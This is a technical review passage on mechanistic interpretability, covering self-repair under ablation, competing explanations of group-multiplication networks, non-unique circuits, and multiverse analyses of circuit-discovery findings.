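For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logit, even though an ablation can also break later layers that rely on the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit across 1,209 factual prompts. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to contribute more.

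Some of the compensation does not replace anything. Late MLPs often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has raised it less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model in which a part $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$:

- Erasure: $f = -x$, so the output is always 0.
- Self-repair: $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$.

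Setting $x$ to 0 doesn't change the output under self-repair or erasure, so the total effect is zero in both cases. But under self-repair the part was producing the output until someone removed it, while under erasure its contribution never reached the output.

The direct effect also misses most of what early layers contribute. Ablating these layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. Ranking layers by direct effect would leave out the early ones, but ranking them by total effect would put the middle layers too low.

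Whole layers are a crude unit, and one could hope that single heads behave more simply. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

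Many heads in later layers were partly repaired after ablation, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Measuring heads instead of layers therefore did not remove the problem. However, Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not repaired, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of heads.

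Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model scales up whatever is left:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here $S'$ is the value after the ablation. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The size of the offset depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream became shorter on every token examined under zero ablation, but on only 91% of them under resampling.

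Self-repair of this kind is a side effect of the intervention, not a backup the model has learned. Rushing and Nanda think most circuits are still valid despite this problem, because a few parts have far larger effects than the rest and stay important even if the estimates are too low by half. That seems right for deciding which parts belong in a circuit, except in borderline cases, but it is less reassuring for claims about how much each part contributes.

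Layers can also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors neighbouring layers write to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

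In such a model, ablating one layer also removes the need for the next layer's correction, so a pair of neighbouring layers may be a more sensible unit than either one alone. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2's single-layer effects may therefore be a poor guide to those in newer models, which matters because many classic results come from GPT-2.

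### Heads and whole layers in newer work

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures one behaviour with several units. The behaviour is a shortcut, in which a model relies on a name in its prompt. The paper reports how far the rate of shortcut answers fell when researchers ablated single heads, ablated all heads in a layer, or blocked only the attention links between a marker token and the name:

| Intervention | Largest fall in shortcut rate |
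|---|---|
| One head | 8.8 points |
| All heads in one layer | 12.2 points (layer 12) |
| Marker-to-name links in one layer | 41.2 points (layer 16) |

Blocking specific attention links in layer 16 removed a large part of the shortcut. Ablating all the heads in that layer is a broader intervention that disables the same links, yet it lowered the rate by less than 5 points. Someone who ablated only heads would therefore conclude that the shortcut is spread thinly over the model. Perhaps other heads in layer 16 counteract the shortcut, so removing them as well offsets the effect of disabling the links. Blocking a link may also send attention to other tokens and disturb the model in a new way.

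Blocking the links in a window of four layers had a stronger effect than blocking them in any single layer, which suggests that several layers redundantly read the name.

A different kind of comparison comes from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They tested two ways of making a model perform a task, such as naming capitals, without giving it any examples. One adds up the average outputs of selected heads, as in the work on function vectors, and inserts the sum at one layer. The other copies in the whole residual stream from a prompt that does contain examples. They applied these methods to up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and compared the results with the model's accuracy when it sees five examples:

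| Method | Reaches half of five-example accuracy | Reaches 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% |
| Whole stream at one layer | 69% | 35% |
| Selected heads, best settings found | 76% | 52% |

With default settings, the whole stream works better than selected heads, but after tuning, the selected heads work better. However, the tuning favored the heads. For each layer, Da Silva and colleagues could choose from 64 combinations of eight head counts and eight strengths, and they kept the best result on a test set of 50 words. For the stream, they could choose only the layer.

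Their results also suggest that a handful of heads is not always enough. In GPT-J, where earlier researchers had developed the method, performance levelled off after about ten heads. When Mistral-v0.3 7B had to name capitals, the method had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translating from English also took more heads than translating into English. These counts show how many heads one must combine to trigger a task from outside, and the model may need fewer when it reads real examples.

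Researchers can also group heads by how they are connected instead of by layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the model's weights to estimate how strongly each head can pass information to each later one, and sorted the heads into communities. One community contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit. Ablating it destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its prompt. Wang also found that deleting two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96% of this ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Copying can therefore be traced either to a specific set of heads or to a channel that many heads share.

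### Which unit suits which question?

Mueller and colleagues argue that layers are a sensible place to start, because there are few of them and even a slow method can cover them all. But layers are too coarse to be the end of the analysis. A layer has many functions, so ablating it often damages more than the behaviour under study, and the result doesn't show how the layer works. Layers are the right unit for someone who plans to delete them to reduce the compute a model needs, since what matters then is the total effect of removing a layer, though that effect depends on whether the model has to write its answers.

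Heads are a suitable unit for studying how information gets from one token to another. A head can have several functions, so blocking one attention link is a closer test of a claim about what the head reads than removing the whole head. The direct effect is more informative than an ablation about what a head itself contributes to the answer, but predicting what happens when the head is removed requires the total effect.

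Windows and other groups suit claims about a region of the model. They are also necessary for showing that a behaviour is spread over many parts. Small single effects are not enough to show this, though researchers sometimes infer it from them, because single effects are also small when just a few parts are responsible for the behaviour and can replace each other. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), ablating single heads suggested that many heads carry information from an image to the text. The researchers then ablated 75% of the heads at a time, which leaves fewer heads available to compensate, and estimated each head's contribution from the results. When they ablated more than half of the heads at a time, the method needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness than when they ablated smaller groups. Part of the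 apparent spread had therefore come from testing too few heads at once.

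## Can two different explanations of one network both pass their tests?

If several parts of a network can do the same job, two researchers can find different circuits for one behaviour, and both circuits can pass the usual tests. Researchers can also disagree about the algorithm a network uses, as two groups did after training the same kind of small network on the same task. The network is small enough to run on every possible input, so missing data can't explain their disagreement.

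### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives a permutation of the five items. Doing $y$ and then $x$ gives their product, written $xy$. The 120 permutations together with this operation form a group named $S_5$.

The network receives two permutations and has to name their product. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative:

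$$n(x, y) = \text{ReLU}\big(L(x) + R(y)\big)$$

A final matrix turns the 128 results into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. Their explanation uses representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations, so $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

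1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each possible answer $z$, multiply the result by $\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit.

If $z$ is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The cosine terms in the network that adds modulo 113 are a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

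The simplest useful representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, with the entry +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. It narrows the answer down to 60 permutations. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough by itself to identify the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues had extensive evidence for this explanation. In the network they studied most closely, the traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings, the stored vectors for the input permutations, also consisted almost entirely of these two representations. Of the 128 neurons, 119 corresponded to the standard representation, 7 corresponded to the even-or-odd one, and 2 were always off. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the standard matrix of $xy$, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well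 above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the parts that the explanation treats as noise did not raise the loss and often lowered it.

### Counting shared cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and found a different algorithm. It is easiest to see in a single neuron. Suppose $y$ moves the item in place 5 to place $k$, and $x$ moves the item in place $j$ to place 1. The neuron in their example computes

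$$L(x) = 6 - 2j, \qquad R(y) = 2k - 6, \qquad L(x) + R(y) = 2(k - j)$$

The sum is zero exactly when $j = k$, and then the product $xy$ moves the item in place 5 to place 1 by way of place $k$. ReLU discards negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The two activations add up to $2|k - j|$. If this is above zero, the product doesn't move the item in place 5 to place 1, so the network can rule out the 24 permutations that do.

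Those 24 permutations form a coset, which is the set produced by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside $S_5$) by the same permutation. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and knowing which pairs apply to the product is enough to identify it. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on permutations of six items. For each neuron, they searched for the subgroup whose cosets best explained its values. Grouping the permutations by these cosets reduced the variance for over 99.2% of neurons, in most cases to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, and the other two scored 98 and 99%.

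### Why the same evidence fitted both

The strongest evidence for matrix multiplication was that the logits follow the trace. But for the standard representation, the trace is just a count. It equals the number of items that $xy$ and the candidate answer $z$ send to the same place, minus one:

| Candidate answer | Items sent to the same place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 |
| Differs by one swap | 3 | 2 |
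| Differs by a cycle of three items | 2 | 1 |
| Differs for every item | 0 | −1 |

The middle column is also the number of these cosets that contain both $xy$ and $z$. A network that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices and one that counts shared cosets can therefore produce the same logits, up to a constant that makes no difference, so we can't tell them apart by measuring the logits.

Measurements inside the network had a similar problem. A function that is constant on each coset is always built from the entries of a few representations, so the embeddings would look like matrix entries even if the network never used them as matrices. Ablating those entries would break either algorithm.

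Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the even-or-odd representation, where it amounts to multiplying +1 and −1. They also ran interventions, and the results matched the coset explanation. For instance, replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix explanation did not predict.

These interventions turned out to be weak evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so a network can't solve the task with cosets. The accuracies still changed in much the same way:

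| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU of $u$ equals $(u + |u|)/2$, and in their description of the network the $u/2$ terms cancel when summed across neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

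### The structure both groups had missed

Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix of any permutation just shuffles them. For a permutation $g$, each neuron's input has the form

$$a^\top \rho(g)\, b$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed direction. This is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. It also takes at most five values, one for each vector that $b$ can become, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

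The new part of their explanation is how the neurons work together. The network has a neuron (or several that act as one) for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, and all of these neurons share the same $a$, so the sum of the neurons' outputs depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the true product.

It also explained why networks in the 2023 results learned the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation, which requires 25 neurons, and 10 for the other, which requires 100.

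Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a proof that the network is accurate. The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the correct logit's lead over the others. It then calculates the largest possible difference between the real network's logits and the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should yield a proof of high accuracy that takes less time than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

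| Method | Mean accuracy proved, 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% |
| Vector-set explanation, only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% |

Running the network on every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while the vector-set proof took 0.75. The researchers got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation because it leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

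A score of 0% doesn't show that the coset explanation is false. The explanation leaves many weights unspecified, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible values, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The test is more informative when an explanation passes, but the failures of their own explanation were also useful. In many of the networks with poor results, they found that the direction $a$ varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors were missing. They therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all 100 have the two properties that the earlier papers reported.

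### Every explanation of a tiny network

The permutation dispute involved two explanations that people happened to think of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried to count all the explanations that would pass. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and where.

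The researchers tried both usual orders of work. In one, they looked for circuits first. They ran every possible sub-network by itself, kept those that computed XOR without error, and listed every labelling of their neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

In the other, they chose the algorithm first and searched for neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interventions. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly. Even after excluding redundant placements, there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

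The counts grew quickly with size. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. (These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing.)

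Finding 85 circuits doesn't mean there are 85 separate mechanisms. The researchers didn't restrict the count to the smallest circuits, so some may differ from others only by a harmless extra connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so many labellings can easily fit. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, though only up to four gates. A network trained on a wide range of data could have fewer alternative explanations.

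But scale alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Just its last few layers, with at most three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Interchangeable neurons in pretrained models

Although nobody can list every explanation of a language model, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, listed every subset of small groups of neurons in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model then preferred the simpler question's answer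 ("Simba") to the original one ("Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

When Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these 12 neurons, a few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer, so the full group is not necessarily the mechanism. Among the questions on which the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also used the logit difference to judge whether the answer changed, and did not check these separate subsets by having the model write an answer.

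In another experiment, 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B passed most of the usual checks without seeming to carry any information about the question. Setting them to zero lowered the model's lead for the right capital by 27%, zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing result fits both the explanation that these neurons store the capital and the explanation that they supply a constant the model needs, and only the replacement experiment distinguishes the two.

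### Circuits for rare and common words

Even when researchers find clearly different circuits, the model may be doing the same thing in each case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

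Judged by their structure, the circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small, at 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, but statistically reliable in all of them. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model except the smallest.

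To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only the fully shared edges were used.

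The search was also unstable. Only about a quarter of the edges in Pythia-1.4B recurred in all three runs on the same band, but a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's data.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges of the smaller ones. That seems plausible, because the gap didn't carry over to a subject-verb agreement task, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Edges also worked 1.6 to 2.9 points better on their own frequency band than on others. This advantage was no longer significant when the researchers ablated with zeros or averages, but those ablations also lowered accuracy a lot in the larger models, so a small difference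 would have been hard to see.

### Scoring by source or by edge

The scoring method can hide how incomplete a circuit is. In edge-level scoring, only the edges selected by the search carry their normal values. In source-level scoring, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including any the search did not select. Testing a set of edges by ablating nodes has the same problem.

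The effect was largest for the edges shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B. This core got about 12% of the answers right when scored by edge and about 97% when scored by source, a gap of 85 points. The gap for the shared core in Pythia-70M was 22 points. The core has more to gain from the extra edges than a full circuit does because it is much smaller. Someone who used only source-level scoring would conclude that the core is nearly sufficient in the largest model, although it needs many more connections to work.

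*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends scoring mainly by edge and treating source-level scores as an upper limit.

### Could the test have found a real difference?

A method that can't detect separate mechanisms would also make all circuits appear to work alike. To test the method on a known difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines the rule. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorised in training.

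Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the opposite, so the rules clearly relied on different parts. The researchers then applied the full procedure to these six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer | 99.9% | −6% |

(The transfer figures are not strictly comparable. For the same rule, it is accuracy on another run's data relative to the circuit's own. For different rules, it is the benefit of a rule's specific edges on the other rule, relative to their benefit on their own.)

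This control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, but it shows only that the method detects a large, deliberately built difference. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their parts and differ in subtler ways.

The study is also limited to one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the input. Its circuits don't record token positions, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, the test would count this as the same mechanism. The results for subject-verb agreement were similar, with transfer of 94 to 99%, but in one of the five models, circuits did slightly better on their own band. Different circuits also aren't always equivalent. Mahale reports that the IOI circuits produced by different specifications are not functionally interchangeable.

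### One mechanism, several questions or no single answer?

Researchers draw three different conclusions from cases like these.

One view is that each network has a single mechanism, which better measurements will find. The weights are fixed and determine every activation on every input, so there is a definite fact about what the network computes and how. On this view, rival explanations pass the same tests because the tests are too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example. An input $X$ is copied to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are equally small. But when $A$ is set to 0 while $X$ is 1, the real network still outputs 1, while the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. The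 same test on $B$ rules out the other circuit, which leaves the circuit that contains both nodes. The permutation networks also support this view, since closer study showed that in about half of them, two competing algorithms were partial descriptions of one structure.

Others see no conflict, because different measures capture different things. The edge in the X-Proportion model that carries only positions belongs in the circuit under zero ablation and not under resampling, and both results are correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified description that approximates a circuit's output, and notes that one circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. A description in terms of matrices therefore need not conflict with one in terms of neurons. Someone who wants to predict or control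 a model may also need only an explanation that works well for that purpose, whether or not it is the only one.

This answer is convincing when the questions differ, but it doesn't cover the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to be explained, the level of description and the criteria. The explanations they counted still disagree about which gates the network computes or where it computes them. This disagreement is the main argument for the third position, that current criteria do not determine a single explanation. The algorithm-first search already used interventions, so calling for more of them isn't enough. The proof that unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to any algorithm for its task also supports this position. The problem may even be permanent. Méloux and colleagues compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations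 describe the world differently but make identical predictions. But their results establish only that the present criteria are too weak, which someone who believes in a single mechanism can accept.

Some experiments could help decide between these positions. If two explanations disagree, researchers can first repeat both analyses with the same measured quantity, ablation and level of detail. If the disagreement disappears, the researchers were asking two different questions. If it remains, they can look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, as in the example with $A$ and $B$. If the network has a single mechanism, such tests should eventually rule out all but one explanation, or leave several that differ only in notation.

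Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. The XOR networks are a good place to try such criteria, because one can count the explanations that pass. If only one passed, and this held as the networks grew, that would be strong evidence for a single mechanism. If thousands still passed, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the evidence isn't enough to single out one explanation.

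In language models, ablating different circuits for the same behaviour, first separately and then together, would help. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* names this kind of test as the way to find out whether a model has several independent pathways or whether the search just keeps different parts of one redundant network. Some results already count against fully independent pathways. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy on the copying task to below 0.5%, but the model should have kept working if another circuit had been a complete spare.

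## How can a researcher test whether a finding depends on such choices?

Swapping one ablation for another shows whether that choice matters while everything else stays fixed. But choices combine, so seven choices with three options each allow 2,187 analyses, and a paper usually reports one. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, and interpretability researchers have begun to adopt their solution of running all the defensible analyses and looking at the spread of results.

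### Multiverse analysis

The problem can be severe even when nobody is trying to get a particular result. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one neuroimaging dataset. No two teams prepared the data the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis. They applied it to a published study of 275 women, which had found that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (p = 0.012). To test this, a researcher has to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who is dating counts as single, and whom to exclude. The options, which mostly came from the original research team's own publications, gave 180 combinations,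 of which 60 were inconsistent. They ran the analysis with each of the other 120, and only 7 (6%) gave a significant result, about as many as one would expect if there were no effect.

In a follow-up study of 502 women, 42% of 210 analyses were significant. Comparing them showed that the effect disappeared in most analyses that counted dating women as having a partner. A clearer question about relationships would have removed the need to make that choice, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. Registering one analysis in advance stops researchers from picking the most convenient result, but readers still don't learn what the other analyses would have shown.

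In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method. They sort the estimates from all reasonable specifications by size and plot them above a grid that shows the choices behind each one. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely repeat another one. Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 of those were also statistically significant.

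Simonsohn and colleagues test whether a whole curve could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the names among the hurricanes and rerunning all the specifications. Shuffled names can't have any effect, so the results show what the curve looks like when the names have no effect. For a circuit, a researcher can get a rough equivalent by applying the same analysis to random sets of edges.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

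Mahale's 2026 study of the IOI task in GPT-2 small is a multiverse analysis of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same statement. Mahale varied seven choices, including the measured quantity, the ablation, the search objective and the random seed, using only options from published implementations. The same program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers the behaviour is in and whether it involves few or many parts.

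Mahale preregistered the plan and ran all 15,840 specifications, but only 7,561 produced a claim. One of the seven search objectives did not run on this task, and Mahale did not repair specifications that failed a preset threshold rule. The failures were spread unevenly across the measured quantities, so the remaining specifications give some quantities more weight than others.

Early layers got the credit in 47.9% of the claims and late layers in 43.6%. To summarise the disagreement, Mahale uses the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to claim $c$, then

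$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose three specifications point to early layers and two to late layers. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on early layers, one agrees on late layers, and six disagree, so the flip rate is 60%.

The flip rate can make disagreement seem more widespread than it is. If 90% of a large number of specifications agree on one claim and the rest agree on another, the flip rate is 18%. Two equally common claims give 50%, and four give 75%. The rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%, close to the rate for four equally common claims.

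Mahale then compared only specifications that had something in common:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measured quantity | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Circuit size made a much bigger difference than the measured quantity. Size resulted from the seven choices rather than being one of them, because the threshold rule set the size for each specification.

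Mahale registered a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160M, and specified what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper appeared. A test on another task was also only planned.

### Comparing circuits of different sizes

To see how size can mislead, imagine ten specifications. Five produce circuits of 10 edges, and all five lead to the claim "late layers, few parts". The other five produce circuits of 10,000 edges, and all lead to "early layers, many parts". Circuits of the same size always lead to the same claim, but 25 of the 45 pairs have different sizes, so the overall flip rate is 56%.

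Mahale's data partly fit this pattern. Only about a fifth of all pairs are circuits of the same size, and these disagree 27.5% of the time. Since the overall rate is 73.2%, pairs of different sizes must disagree about 85% of the time.

The 27.5% is itself an average of very different rates:

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
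| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At 5,000 edges and above, every circuit leads to the same claim, but so does every random circuit, so this agreement is not evidence that the finding is robust. Without the two sizes in this range, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 45%, which is probably a better summary of how much specifications disagree.

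Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges disagree less than random ones, so the searches find something about location that chance would not produce. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits disagree more than random ones. This doesn't mean the searches are worse than chance, because large random samples of edges all spread over the model in roughly the same way and so lead to the same claim. If discovered circuits of that size still disagree, different specifications must produce circuits concentrated in different regions of the model.

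Size also affects the most striking structural result, that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit). A circuit of 10 edges and one of 1,000 can't overlap by more than 1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Given the sizes in the table, about 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 4%, whatever edges they contained. If the median is over all pairs, the sizes alone nearly force it to be this low, so it is weak evidence that the searches found different parts.

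Overlap between circuits of equal size needs a random baseline too. If two random circuits each contain a share $p$ of all edges, their expected overlap is roughly

$$J_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits in Pythia-160M contained about 12% of the edges, so they would overlap by about 7% by chance. Two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped by 59%, which is far above chance, but a reader who saw only the 59% might think the search was unreliable.

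### From a circuit to a claim

The flip rate depends on how detailed the claims are. Mahale's claims combine location and number of parts. If they gave only the location, two specifications would disagree about 57% of the time instead of 73%, judging from the shares for early and late layers. Nearly all pairs would disagree if a claim had to list every edge in the circuit, and probably none would if it said only that the behaviour uses some attention heads.

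The rule that turns circuits into claims is also a choice, and a researcher could lower the flip rate by making the claim vaguer. Mahale's rule was at least public and fixed, so nobody could adjust it case by case, but a fixed rule can still be arbitrary. If the border between early and late is at layer 6, circuits centred on layers 5 and 6 lead to opposite claims, while circuits centred on layers 0 and 5 lead to the same one. It would help to recount the flips with a coarser and a finer rule, and with any such borders moved by a layer or two.

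### Do different circuits do the same thing?

One objection is that the circuits might look different but work alike, as they did for rare and common words in the Pythia models. In that case, conflicting claims would be a problem with the descriptions, not the findings.

Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits get the same prompts right. On average, they agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits with unrelated errors would also agree on many prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

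$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each circuit is right. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale got 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

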